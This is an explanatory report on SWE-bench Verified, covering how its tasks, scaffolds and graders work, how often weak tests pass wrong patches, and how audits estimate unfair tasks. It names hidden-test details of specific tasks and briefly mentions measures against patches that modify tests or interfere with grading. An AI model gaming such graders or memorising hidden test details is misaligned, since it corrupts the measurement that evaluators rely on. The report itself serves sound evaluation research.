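# How grading, scaffolds and test environments change scores on SWE-bench Verified

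## What is SWE-bench Verified, and how is a score produced?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that measures how well an AI system can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in an open-source Python project and the maintainers later fixed. The AI system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to fix the problem. Automated tests check whether it succeeded, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

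OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024, together with the researchers behind an older and larger benchmark, SWE-bench. Scores on it soon became standard in the launch material of leading models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, an article on a release by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives a typical comparison, with the new model at 80.6%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%. The set has 500 tasks, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points is one task.

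The score has also been used in safety policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a procedure for tracking whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists the benchmark as one of several evaluations that track the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, of which unaided software engineering is a key component. If a benchmark understates a model's ability, OpenAI could place the model in too low a risk category. OpenAI had concluded that the original SWE-bench did understate ability, because some of its tasks were hard or impossible to solve for reasons unrelated to programming skill.

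### From bug report to task

SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue, and a developer may respond with a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can merge into the project. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories (a repository is a project's code together with its history). They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran the tests with and without each fix. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), they kept a pull request only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it, and the project installed and ran without errors. That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests collected.

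Each surviving pull request has two parts. The gold patch is the human-written fix to the program, which serves as the reference solution. (A patch is a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.) The test patch is the change to the tests, and the AI system never receives it. Running the tests on both versions of the code also sorts them into the two kinds that count for grading. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the gold patch and pass after it, so they check that the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they check that a new fix has not broken something that used to work. This second check is limited because the benchmark runs only the tests in the files that the test patch touches, not the project's full test suite (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

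### The 2024 review

This filtering could not establish whether a task was fair. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, so the hidden test checks for a deprecation warning with the exact wording they chose in the pull request discussion. An agent can't see that discussion, so it could make the setting work and still fail.

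To find such cases, OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to examine a random sample of 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Its own engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks, and prospective reviewers had to pass a test based on those. Reviewers did not need to know the twelve projects beforehand, but they had time to familiarize themselves with each one. They gave every task two main ratings from 0 to 3, one for how badly the issue text underspecified the problem and one for how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. They also estimated how long a developer would need for the fix, and could flag any other problems.

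Three reviewers labelled each task separately, and OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels. It removed any task that received a 2 or 3 on either question. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject correct work. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in total, leaving about 540. From these it kept as many as possible of the tasks rated as taking more than an hour, then chose the rest of the 500 at random. OpenAI thought the procedure was probably overzealous, but accepted losing some good tasks to have more confidence in the others. Some faults still got through.

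The resulting tasks are a fairly narrow sample of programming work. By Brand and Denain's count, nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites, and over 80% come from five projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The reviewers rated 39% of the tasks as fixes of under 15 minutes and another 52% as fixes of 15 minutes to an hour; the gold patches in these two groups change 5 and 14 lines on average. These time estimates may be too low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers attempt four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, but they suggest that an outsider can take a long time to find a "trivial" fix.

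### One task from start to finish

One task that OpenAI shows as a good example comes from sympy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user had given the expression (2*x)/(x-1) to kernS, a function that reads a formula from text, and it crashed because it used the variable "kern" before assigning it a value. The issue quotes the input and the error message. Reviewers gave the task a severity score of 0 on both questions.

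Two programs handle such a task, the scaffold and the evaluation harness. The scaffold gives the model prompts and tools, manages its context (the text the model works from at each step) and controls when the model retries or stops. A model together with its scaffold is called an agent. After the agent finishes, the evaluation harness starts the containers, applies the agent's patch, runs the tests and records the result. Confusingly, many papers and leaderboards also call the scaffold a "harness".

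The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment that the evaluator can discard afterwards. Docker, a widely used packaging tool, creates the container from a sandbox image, which stores the repository as it was before the fix, along with the libraries it needs. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes three layers of images: a base that all tasks share, about 60 environment images with different Python set-ups, and, built on those, an image for each task. SWE-bench's *Quick Start Guide* recommends testing the installation by submitting the gold patches. When the Docker version of the evaluation harness came out in June 2024, SWE-bench (2024) reported that the gold patches consistently solved 2,289 of the 2,294 original tasks.

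Evaluators already differ in which tasks they run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research group runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines; some have tests that need a network connection, for instance. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic later fixed the rest and switched to all 500. Evaluators also have to decide what the model can access from inside the container. Epoch AI blocks the network and deletes all repository history from after the issue, since that history includes the human fix.

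**Giving the agent the issue.** The agent receives the text of the kernS issue and the repository, but not the hidden tests. The evaluator writes the accompanying prompt. Epoch AI's prompt lists the available tools and the size of the token budget (tokens are the words or word fragments that models read and write). Epoch AI also instructs the model not to modify the tests, because a model allowed to change them might also rename a function during a sensible clean-up, and the hidden tests, which call the old name, would then fail.

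**Editing the code.** In the simplest scaffolds, the model issues one action, such as a command to search the files, reads the output, and then issues the next. For kernS, it might run the user's example to reproduce the crash, open the function, edit it so that "kern" always has a value, and run the example again. The evaluator chooses the scaffold, the tools, the usage limit and the model's settings. Epoch AI provides a command line and two editing tools, and caps each attempt at 2 million tokens of new text plus 20 million re-read from memory. The benchmark's maintainers run one public ranking in which every model uses a small scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line, and another that accepts any system, including those that make several attempts and review them. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's written answer and set the temperature (which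 controls randomness) to zero where it could. Version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calls and does not set the temperature. The maintainers caution that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

**Extracting the patch.** When the agent signals that it is finished, the scaffold compares the edited files with the originals and saves the difference as a patch. Evaluators also need a rule for agents that run out of budget before finishing. Epoch AI submits the code as it stands at that point. If a scaffold produces several candidate patches, it must choose one to submit.

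**Running the hidden tests.** The official evaluation harness prepares a container, applies the patch, installs the hidden test files and runs them. For kernS, the new test that decides the result is one line long and checks that the function turns the user's text into the formula 2*x/(x-1). Any patch that does this will pass, however the code is written. Evaluators can run the tests on a local machine or through a cloud service, and they choose how many containers to run at once. Some evaluators also change the list of tests, as Epoch AI has done for one task.

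A test run produces a long text log. A parser matched to the project extracts from it which tests passed and which failed. The evaluation harness then looks up the results for the tests on the task's two lists. The tests, lists and parser together form the grader. Evaluators normally use the official parser unchanged, but those who rebuild the pipeline on other infrastructure have to make sure the logs are still in a format the parser can read.

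A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes, with no partial credit. The evaluation harness writes the result to a report file.

**Averaging.** The share of tasks resolved is the resolve rate, so that 480 resolved tasks out of 500 make 96.0%. Because models are partly random, an agent that solves the kernS task today may miss it tomorrow. The quantity of interest is therefore pass@1, the probability that one attempt solves a task, averaged over the tasks. With N tasks, n independent runs of each, and cᵢ successes on task i, the estimate is

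pass@1 ≈ (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / n).

A task that the agent solves in three out of five runs thus contributes 0.6. With n = 1, the formula gives the resolve rate of a single run, and many published scores are single-run rates. The evaluator chooses n and decides what counts as one attempt. Brand and Denain recommend looking at scores from a single continuous run of the model, not from a result selected from several tries, because a single run is closer to what a user of a coding tool gets.

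The choice of tasks also affects the score, since it sets N. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it excludes could shift a score by at most 3.2 points. For GPT-5 Mini, its only example, the shift was 0.1 points.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

When SWE-bench Verified was released in August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of its tasks with Agentless, the best of the open-source scaffolds that OpenAI tried. The same combination had resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench. The new set was partly easier, as it had a smaller share of tasks that take more than an hour. But scores also rose within each band of difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. This is what one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks from every band. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, so a repeat run could give somewhat different figures.

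Scores rose quickly over the following year. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, examined the 133 entries on the public Verified leaderboard up to 18 September 2025, most of them from companies, and found a median score of 46.6% and a best score of 76.8%. The best scores then seemed to level off. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that the top score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the models or the remaining tasks were at fault.

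In April 2026 a co-creator of SWE-bench wrote on Hacker News that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9%, and congratulated Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos Preview had reached that score. A table in R&D World (2026), compiled from Anthropic's documents, shows its successors Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% by June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports an average of 96.0% over five trials.

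The testing company Vals AI measured the same model, Opus 5, at 97.0% using mini-SWE-agent, which left 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved. The two evaluators, both competent, differed by five tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking dated 1 September 2026, lists seven models from five developers at 95% or above. A DeepSeek model in second place, at 96.4%, cost 10 cents a task, against $1.29 for Opus 5. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on the same day as the ranking, gives results on three other members of the SWE-bench family but none on Verified. OpenAI had been recommending a different benchmark since February.

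## How often does the grader pass a wrong patch?

The grader may accept a wrong patch because the tests don't cover all the behaviour that the issue asks for, because the test that would expose the mistake is in a file that the grader never runs, or because the parser misses a test when it reads the log. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used extra tests to find wrong patches, and estimated that such patches inflate scores by anywhere from less than 1 to almost 15 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the teams decided that a patch was wrong.

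### Tests that miss part of the required behaviour

A weak test lets an incorrect patch pass. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. Seaborn's PolyFit function fits a curve to points with x and y values. To resolve issue seaborn-3010, a patch must make PolyFit handle missing values, and the hidden test uses data with gaps in both x and y.

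An agent from IBM wrote a patch that deletes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The function therefore works when a point lacks both values, but stops with an error when a point lacks only its x value. The patch passed the hidden test, which covers only the first case, and failed when Yu and colleagues added a test with gaps in x alone.

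Developers usually write such tests to confirm their own fix, so they have little reason to check for mistakes they did not make. OpenAI's 2024 review was not designed to catch the problem either, since its reviewers did not rate how likely the tests were to accept an invalid solution.

### Tests that the grader does not run

The grader runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so it sometimes skips an existing developer-written test that would catch the mistake. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured the effect of this on 877 passing patches from three agents. For each one, they ran all the test files in the repository, once with the agent's patch and once with the gold patch. They counted the agent's patch as wrong if at least one test failed with it but passed with the gold patch. Some tests fail at random, so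 they ran each test that showed this difference another 20 times with the gold patch and discarded the unstable ones. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces.

This rejected 68 patches, or 7.8%. The score of CodeStory, the best of the three agents, fell from 62.2% to 57.0%. Learn-by-interact fell from 60.2% to 55.6%, and OpenHands from 53.0% to 49.2%. The average drop across the three was 4.5 percentage points.

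One of the 68 was CodeStory's patch for django-13279. The fix was supposed to make Django encode session data in its older format when a certain setting is on. The patch encoded the data, but Django's existing function for decoding that format could not read the result. A test in another file covers that function, but the grader never ran it.

These rejections are hard to dispute because human developers wrote the tests, and the original fix didn't change the files containing them, so nobody had tailored them to the gold patch. Running these tests during grading would also be a simple remedy, although a benchmark maintainer would first have to remove the unstable tests and style checks.

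### A parser that misreads test names

Django's test log usually gives a test's name and its result on one line. If the developer gave the test a description, however, the name comes on one line and the description and result on the next. This happens in django-13710:

```
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

The original parser looks for a line that ends in "... ok" and takes everything before that as the test's name. The pass-to-pass list for this task therefore includes "Regression for #9362", which is not a real test. In another task, django-15278, 55 pass-to-pass entries have this kind of fault.

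A wrong name is harmless if the parser produces the same one when it compiles the lists and when it grades a patch. But if a real test drops out of the lists, a patch can break that test without being marked wrong. Yu and colleagues wrote a parser that searches back through the preceding lines until it finds a proper test name, and used it to compile the lists again. The lists changed for 271 of the 500 tasks. With the new parser and lists, 79 patches that had passed failed. Those patches belong to at most 79 tasks, so in at least 192 of the 271 tasks the faulty list had let no wrong patch pass.

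### How many wrong patches did UTBoost find?

Yu and colleagues also searched for weak tests across the benchmark. They gave GPT-4o the issue, the original test and an outline of the repository. The model chose the files, functions and lines where new tests should go, then wrote the tests, with up to 61 attempts per task. UTBoost ran them on the gold patch and on each agent's patch, and flagged every case where the results differed. Two of the researchers, each with four years of experience in software testing, then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. A case counted only if both agreed that the original tests were inadequate.

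They found weak tests in 26 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and the new tests showed 92 of them to be wrong. Adding the 79 from the parser and subtracting two patches that both methods caught gives 169 wrongly passed patches.

The patches came from 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard, so the average agent lost fewer than four patches, or about 0.75 percentage points. These losses changed 11 of the 45 ranks. Amazon's Q Developer Agent had been first with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

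The count of 169 patches is probably too low. UTBoost can only examine tasks that at least one agent has solved, which were 81.6% of the benchmark at the time, and it finds only the mistakes that GPT-4o's tests catch.

### Stronger tests, larger drops

Boxi Yu, who led that study, later led a second one, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), with a more aggressive method and a stronger model, GPT-5. The team collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025.

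SWE-ABS builds its tests in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 receives the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes more tests for unusual cases. It then rereads the new tests and loosens any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate program traces which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of those lines not yet run.

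In the second stage, GPT-5 deliberately writes wrong versions of the gold patch, called mutants, that still pass the original tests. One mutant is for an issue in astropy, an astronomy library, where a file reader should ignore capitalization, including in the word "NO", which marks a missing value. The gold patch accepts any capitalization. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but rejects "No", which the original tests don't cover. GPT-5 then writes a test that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails. If a mutant is actually a correct alternative, GPT-5 relaxes the tests that reject it. A majority vote of three model judgements decides whether a mutant is equivalent to the gold patch. In a sample of 100 mutants, these verdicts agreed with human ones 98% of the time.

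The final tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%, and lowered the average score by 14.56 points. The leading agent, TRAE with ByteDance's model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores all lay between 70.4% and 78.8%, so a few tasks could move an agent several places. Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 models from the public mini-SWE-agent ranking, where the original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%. No model moved more than three places, and Claude 4.5 Opus stayed first, although its score fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. Weak tests thus raised the scores a great deal but barely changed the broad order of the models.

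### Are the rejected patches really wrong?

A gold patch is only one solution to an issue. If a model writes tests after seeing that solution, some of the tests may require incidental behavior of the gold patch and so reject other patches that are just as good.

SWE-ABS inspected its new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks with tests that were too closely tied to the gold patch. In pytest-7205, for example, pytest (a tool for running tests) crashed when it tried to display a parameter made of raw bytes. The gold patch converts the bytes to text safely and shortens the text to 42 characters. One of the new tests required the output to be at most 42 characters, although the issue does not mention a limit. A patch that used the conversion function's normal limit of 240 characters would fix the crash but fail the test.

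The team corrected the tests for these 53 tasks, and the headline figures include the corrections. They also calculated what happens if one leaves the 53 tasks out, and ran UTBoost's older tests on the same patches:

| Added tests | Tasks on which at least one passing patch now fails | Patches rejected, out of 11,041 | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 | 0.70 points |
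| SWE-ABS, without the 53 tasks | 206 | 1,683 | 11.22 points |
| SWE-ABS, with corrected tests | 251 | 2,184 | 14.56 points |

Without the disputed tasks, the share of rejected patches falls to about 15%. This figure still depends on the team's judgement that the tests for the other 447 tasks are fair. Two authors examined 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error: 47 had faulty logic, 35 were incomplete fixes, and 18 had other errors. But they had no category for valid patches that were wrongly rejected, or for patches where the issue doesn't specify the correct behaviour.

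Some of the rejections are debatable. The issue in django-10973 is a request for Django to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches do not, but they passed the original tests, which use only text passwords. SWE-ABS added a test with a number as the password, and all 25 fail it. A reviewer might call that a bug, or might say that nobody asked Django to support numeric passwords.

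In the second part of their study, Wang and colleagues used a method called PatchDiff to estimate how common such cases are. PatchDiff gives a small model, GPT-4o mini, the gold patch and an agent's patch, and prompts it to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. They kept a test only if it passed in all 20 runs with one patch and failed at least once in 20 runs with the other. By this measure, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch.

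One author examined a sample of 77 of these patches in detail and discussed the unclear ones with a colleague. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the clearly wrong patches was for sympy-22714. When automatic evaluation was off, sympy rejected ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch turned off the check in that situation, so sympy would also accept points that do have imaginary coordinates. Matplotlib-25311 is an undecided case. The plotting library crashed when a user tried to save a figure, because the figure's canvas could not be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas empty when the figure is loaded again, whereas the gold patch keeps it available. The issue does not specify which should happen.

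Wang and colleagues estimate from the 22 wrong patches that 11.0% of all passing patches are incorrect and that this inflates scores by 6.4 points on average (6.2 in their abstract). If every patch that behaved differently were wrong, the average inflation would be 17.3 points. The SWE-ABS results fall between these two figures.

There is therefore good evidence that the scores of late-2024 agents were inflated by about 5 or 6 points, and running all the developers' tests would reveal most of that inflation. The larger drops in SWE-ABS may partly reflect real mistakes that GPT-5 was better at finding, and SWE-ABS also covered different agents. But two-thirds of the patches in Wang and colleagues' sample were undecidable, so the 2,184 patches that SWE-ABS rejected were probably not all clearly wrong. None of these studies includes the 2026 models that score above 90%.

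### Has the official evaluation harness changed?

The maintainers have closed some gaps in the grading code. According to SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the documentation for the evaluation harness, a fail-to-pass test that is skipped now counts as a failure. Without this rule, a patch that caused all of those tests to be skipped would count as a full success. The grader also checks the test command's exit status, a number that shows whether the command ended normally. If the status indicates a problem but the log contains no failed test, the patch does not pass. This check also guards against patches that interfere with grading.

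The grader still decides the result from the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists alone, so the maintainers have not switched to running every test in the repository. At the end of 2025, the leaderboard counted 105 patches as passing that fail UTBoost's tests, so the maintainers had not regraded it with those tests either. It is less clear whether they have adopted UTBoost's corrected parser or its new lists. Martinez and Franch point out that the leaderboards checked correctness only with the tests, and say they knew of no explicit version numbers for the benchmark. Without them, a reader cannot easily tell whether two scores come from the same tests and parser.

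### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In March 2026, METR published a study that used human reviewers instead of more tests. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from pytest and one from Sphinx. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers reviewed 47 of the original human patches and 296 AI-written patches from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

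The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories from the time of each issue. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, and asked them not to object if a patch lacked new tests, because the agents had not been told to write any.

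The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. To adjust for the strictness and inconsistency of human review, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would decline roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

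The adjustment works only if the maintainers treated human and AI patches alike. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which are part of the projects they look after. If they were more lenient with those patches, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so part of the variation may come from differences between the reviewers.

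"Would be merged" is a stricter standard than "is correct", because the maintainers could reject a patch for being wordy or ignoring the project's style, as well as for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code. A patch rejected only for wordiness or style may still fix the bug. METR found that Claude Opus 4 passed the grader more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its additional passing patches were rejected for code quality alone, so its merge rate was hardly better. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, even though they rated around 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being ready to merge.

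The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer can normally revise a patch after a reviewer comments. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. The review was more lenient than usual in one respect, because the projects' automated checks were not available for the old versions of the code and the maintainers may have missed some bugs.

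METR also estimated that, from one model to the next, the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but it considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

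## How often does the grader fail a correct patch?

The grader also fails some patches that do fix the issue. This can happen when a task has a narrow test, which requires an implementation detail that the task description doesn't mention, such as the name of a new function. A wide test, which checks behaviour outside the task description, can have the same effect. Estimates of the share of the 500 tasks with such faults range from about 4% to 23%, mainly because the auditors looked at different tasks and set different thresholds for what counts as a fault.

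### OpenAI's audit of the difficult tasks

To find out why the best scores had levelled off, OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task. If any of them reported a problem, another team checked it.

OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had material faults in the tests or the description. It considered these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human". Of the 138 tasks, 49 (35.5%) had narrow tests, 26 (18.8%) had wide tests and 7 (5.1%) had miscellaneous problems.

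OpenAI's example of a narrow test is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code, and its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what type of value a variable holds. If the code declared that "a" was text, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

The developer who fixed this issue wrote a new function called get_annotation and put it in a file of helper functions. The hidden test file starts by importing get_annotation from that file, but the issue gives no hint of the name. If an agent's patch doesn't create a function with that name in that file, Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests, and the patch fails even if the diagrams it produces are correct.

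The example of a wide test is sympy-18199, which concerns the function nthroot_mod. Given a, n and p, the function looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that it misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, as with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17.

The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues and extended the function to composite moduli (non-prime values of p). The task description contains only the report about zero, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the described change and then failed the tests for the other two issues. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites PAIChecker, an automated checker that found some kind of mismatch between the pull request and the issue in 13.6% of the benchmark's tasks.

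### Is most of the benchmark broken?

The 59.4% is a share of only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also notes. Tasks with unfair tests will be more common in such a sample than in the full benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500.

The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. Some of them probably have faults too, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests must accept the kind of patch a strong model usually writes.

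Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its overall finding but not its verdict on each task. As a result, other researchers can't easily check OpenAI's judgements, and nobody outside the company can recalculate a model's score with the 82 tasks removed.

### Why the estimates differ

Brand and Denain had made a lower estimate for Epoch AI eight months earlier. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five agents on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. If that rate held for all 85 tasks, the benchmark's error rate would be 6%. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved, the error rate would be 10%.

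Epoch AI deliberately judged the tasks strictly, to get an upper bound. For instance, it called one task invalid because the issue mentioned only negative hours, while the tests also covered negative minutes. It thought the rate of invalid tasks might be closer to 5% under a looser standard. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website, but still gives the 5–10% estimate there.

The 10% figure implies a pool of roughly 140 suspect tasks, since 35% of 140 is about 50. OpenAI examined almost the same number, so the difference between 10% and 16.4% comes mostly from how many suspect tasks the reviewers rejected. Epoch AI's reviewers rejected 35% and OpenAI's rejected 59.4%. Epoch AI checked only 40 tasks, so its true rate could be anywhere between about 22% and 50%, which is still below OpenAI's. A likelier explanation than chance is that OpenAI had at least six people read each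 task, and a single report was enough to start a second check. More readers will notice more faults, including some that others might consider minor.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect the description, tests and environment of all 500 tasks. The model judged whether most of five experienced developers, given only the description, could reliably write a solution that passes the tests. A fault was minor if a competent developer could work out the missing information with some effort, for example by consulting reference documents, and major if expertise could not make up for it. From the task files alone, the audit found major faults in 21 tasks and only minor faults in another 36.

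In a second version of the audit, the model could also read records of agents' attempts and their test results. In this version, removing faulty tasks raised mean scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 percentage points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the increase as 9.9% without specifying whether it is relative or in points, but Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' graph of average gains is in percentage points, and they list the leading agent's rise from 79.2% to 90.8% as a gain of 11.6.

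The 9.9-point gain comes from removing every task with a major or minor fault. Removing only the tasks with major faults gives a gain of about 5 points. The audit of the task files found major faults in 4.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Liu and colleagues also mention quality problems in over a quarter of tasks, which is the rate of major faults across all 168 benchmarks in the audit.

Removing tasks that most agents fail raises the average score even if the tests for those tasks were fair, so a gain in score doesn't measure the grader's error rate either. The leading agent had solved 396 tasks, so the audit must have removed at least 64 tasks to bring its score to 90.8%, and more if the agent had solved any of the removed tasks.

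A model that can see failed attempts may wrongly attribute the failures to faults in the tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked for this and found that the additional major faults were not confined to tasks that agents had failed. Human reviewers fully agreed with 23 of the 25 major findings they checked for SWE-bench Verified. The audit flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without access to OpenAI's post.

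The highest estimate is from Aggarwal and Hu, who gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the issue and the tests for each task. They asked both models whether every reasonable correct fix would pass the fail-to-pass tests. If both answered that some of these fixes would fail, Aggarwal and Hu counted the task as overspecified, a term that covers both narrow and wide tests.

One such task is django-16667, in which a date field crashes if a user enters a very large year. The test requires the code to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue does not specify a return value. A patch that returned the user's original values would stop the crash but still fail the test.

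By this standard, 117 tasks, or 23.4%, are overspecified. The problem is severe in 39 of them, where the tests depend on how the developer wrote the fix. To check the method, Aggarwal and Hu ran it on 112 tasks that human auditors had already found overspecified and 94 that seemed to be fine. It flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the others. Both groups were clear cases, so the error rate on borderline tasks is unknown. The models also had no access to the repository, where existing code sometimes settles a detail that the issue leaves open.

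| Audit | Tasks examined | What counts as a fault | Faulty tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 that five top agents all failed | Unclear issue or overly restrictive tests | About 25 to 50 (extrapolated) | 5–10% |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | Material fault in the tests or description | 82 | 16.4% |
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, task files only | All 500 | Major fault | 21 | 4.2% |
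| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, task files only | All 500 | Major or minor fault | 57 | 11.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | At least one reasonable correct fix would fail | 117 | 23.4% |

Much of the spread in the table comes from the different definitions of a fault in the third column. A test that rejects one sensible patch in ten is faulty by Aggarwal and Hu's definition, but it does not meet the stricter standard of making a task "extremely difficult or impossible".

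### Would the failed patches pass fairer tests?

These audits predict that correct patches will fail, but they don't measure how many have. To find out, Aggarwal and Hu took patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the public leaderboard. They selected those that had failed a fail-to-pass test on one of the 117 tasks but had not broken any pass-to-pass test. This gave them 2,186 patches for 108 tasks.

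Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the tests, loosening only the requirements that the issue doesn't specify. Aggarwal and Hu accepted a rewritten test file only if the unfixed code still failed it, the gold patch passed it, and the patches that had passed the original tests still passed. The model produced an accepted file for 93 of the 108 tasks and declined to change the other 15. With the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

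Some of these patches clearly failed because the test was too narrow. In django-11790, the username field on the login form had lost its "maxlength" attribute, which limits how much a user can type. The original test requires the code to store the limit as the number 255. One agent stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page.

In pylint-4661, the user asked pylint to stop keeping data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data in ~/.local/share. The test instead requires the cache directory. All 30 agents failed this task, but all 30 patches passed the rewritten test.

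Loosening a test lets more patches pass whether or not the original was unfair, and some of those patches will be wrong. The new test for pylint-4661, for instance, would also accept a temporary folder that the issue gives no reason to use. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones. Most of these were for five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had been right to reject them.

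The 61% therefore overestimates how many of the failed patches were correct. If all of them were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound.

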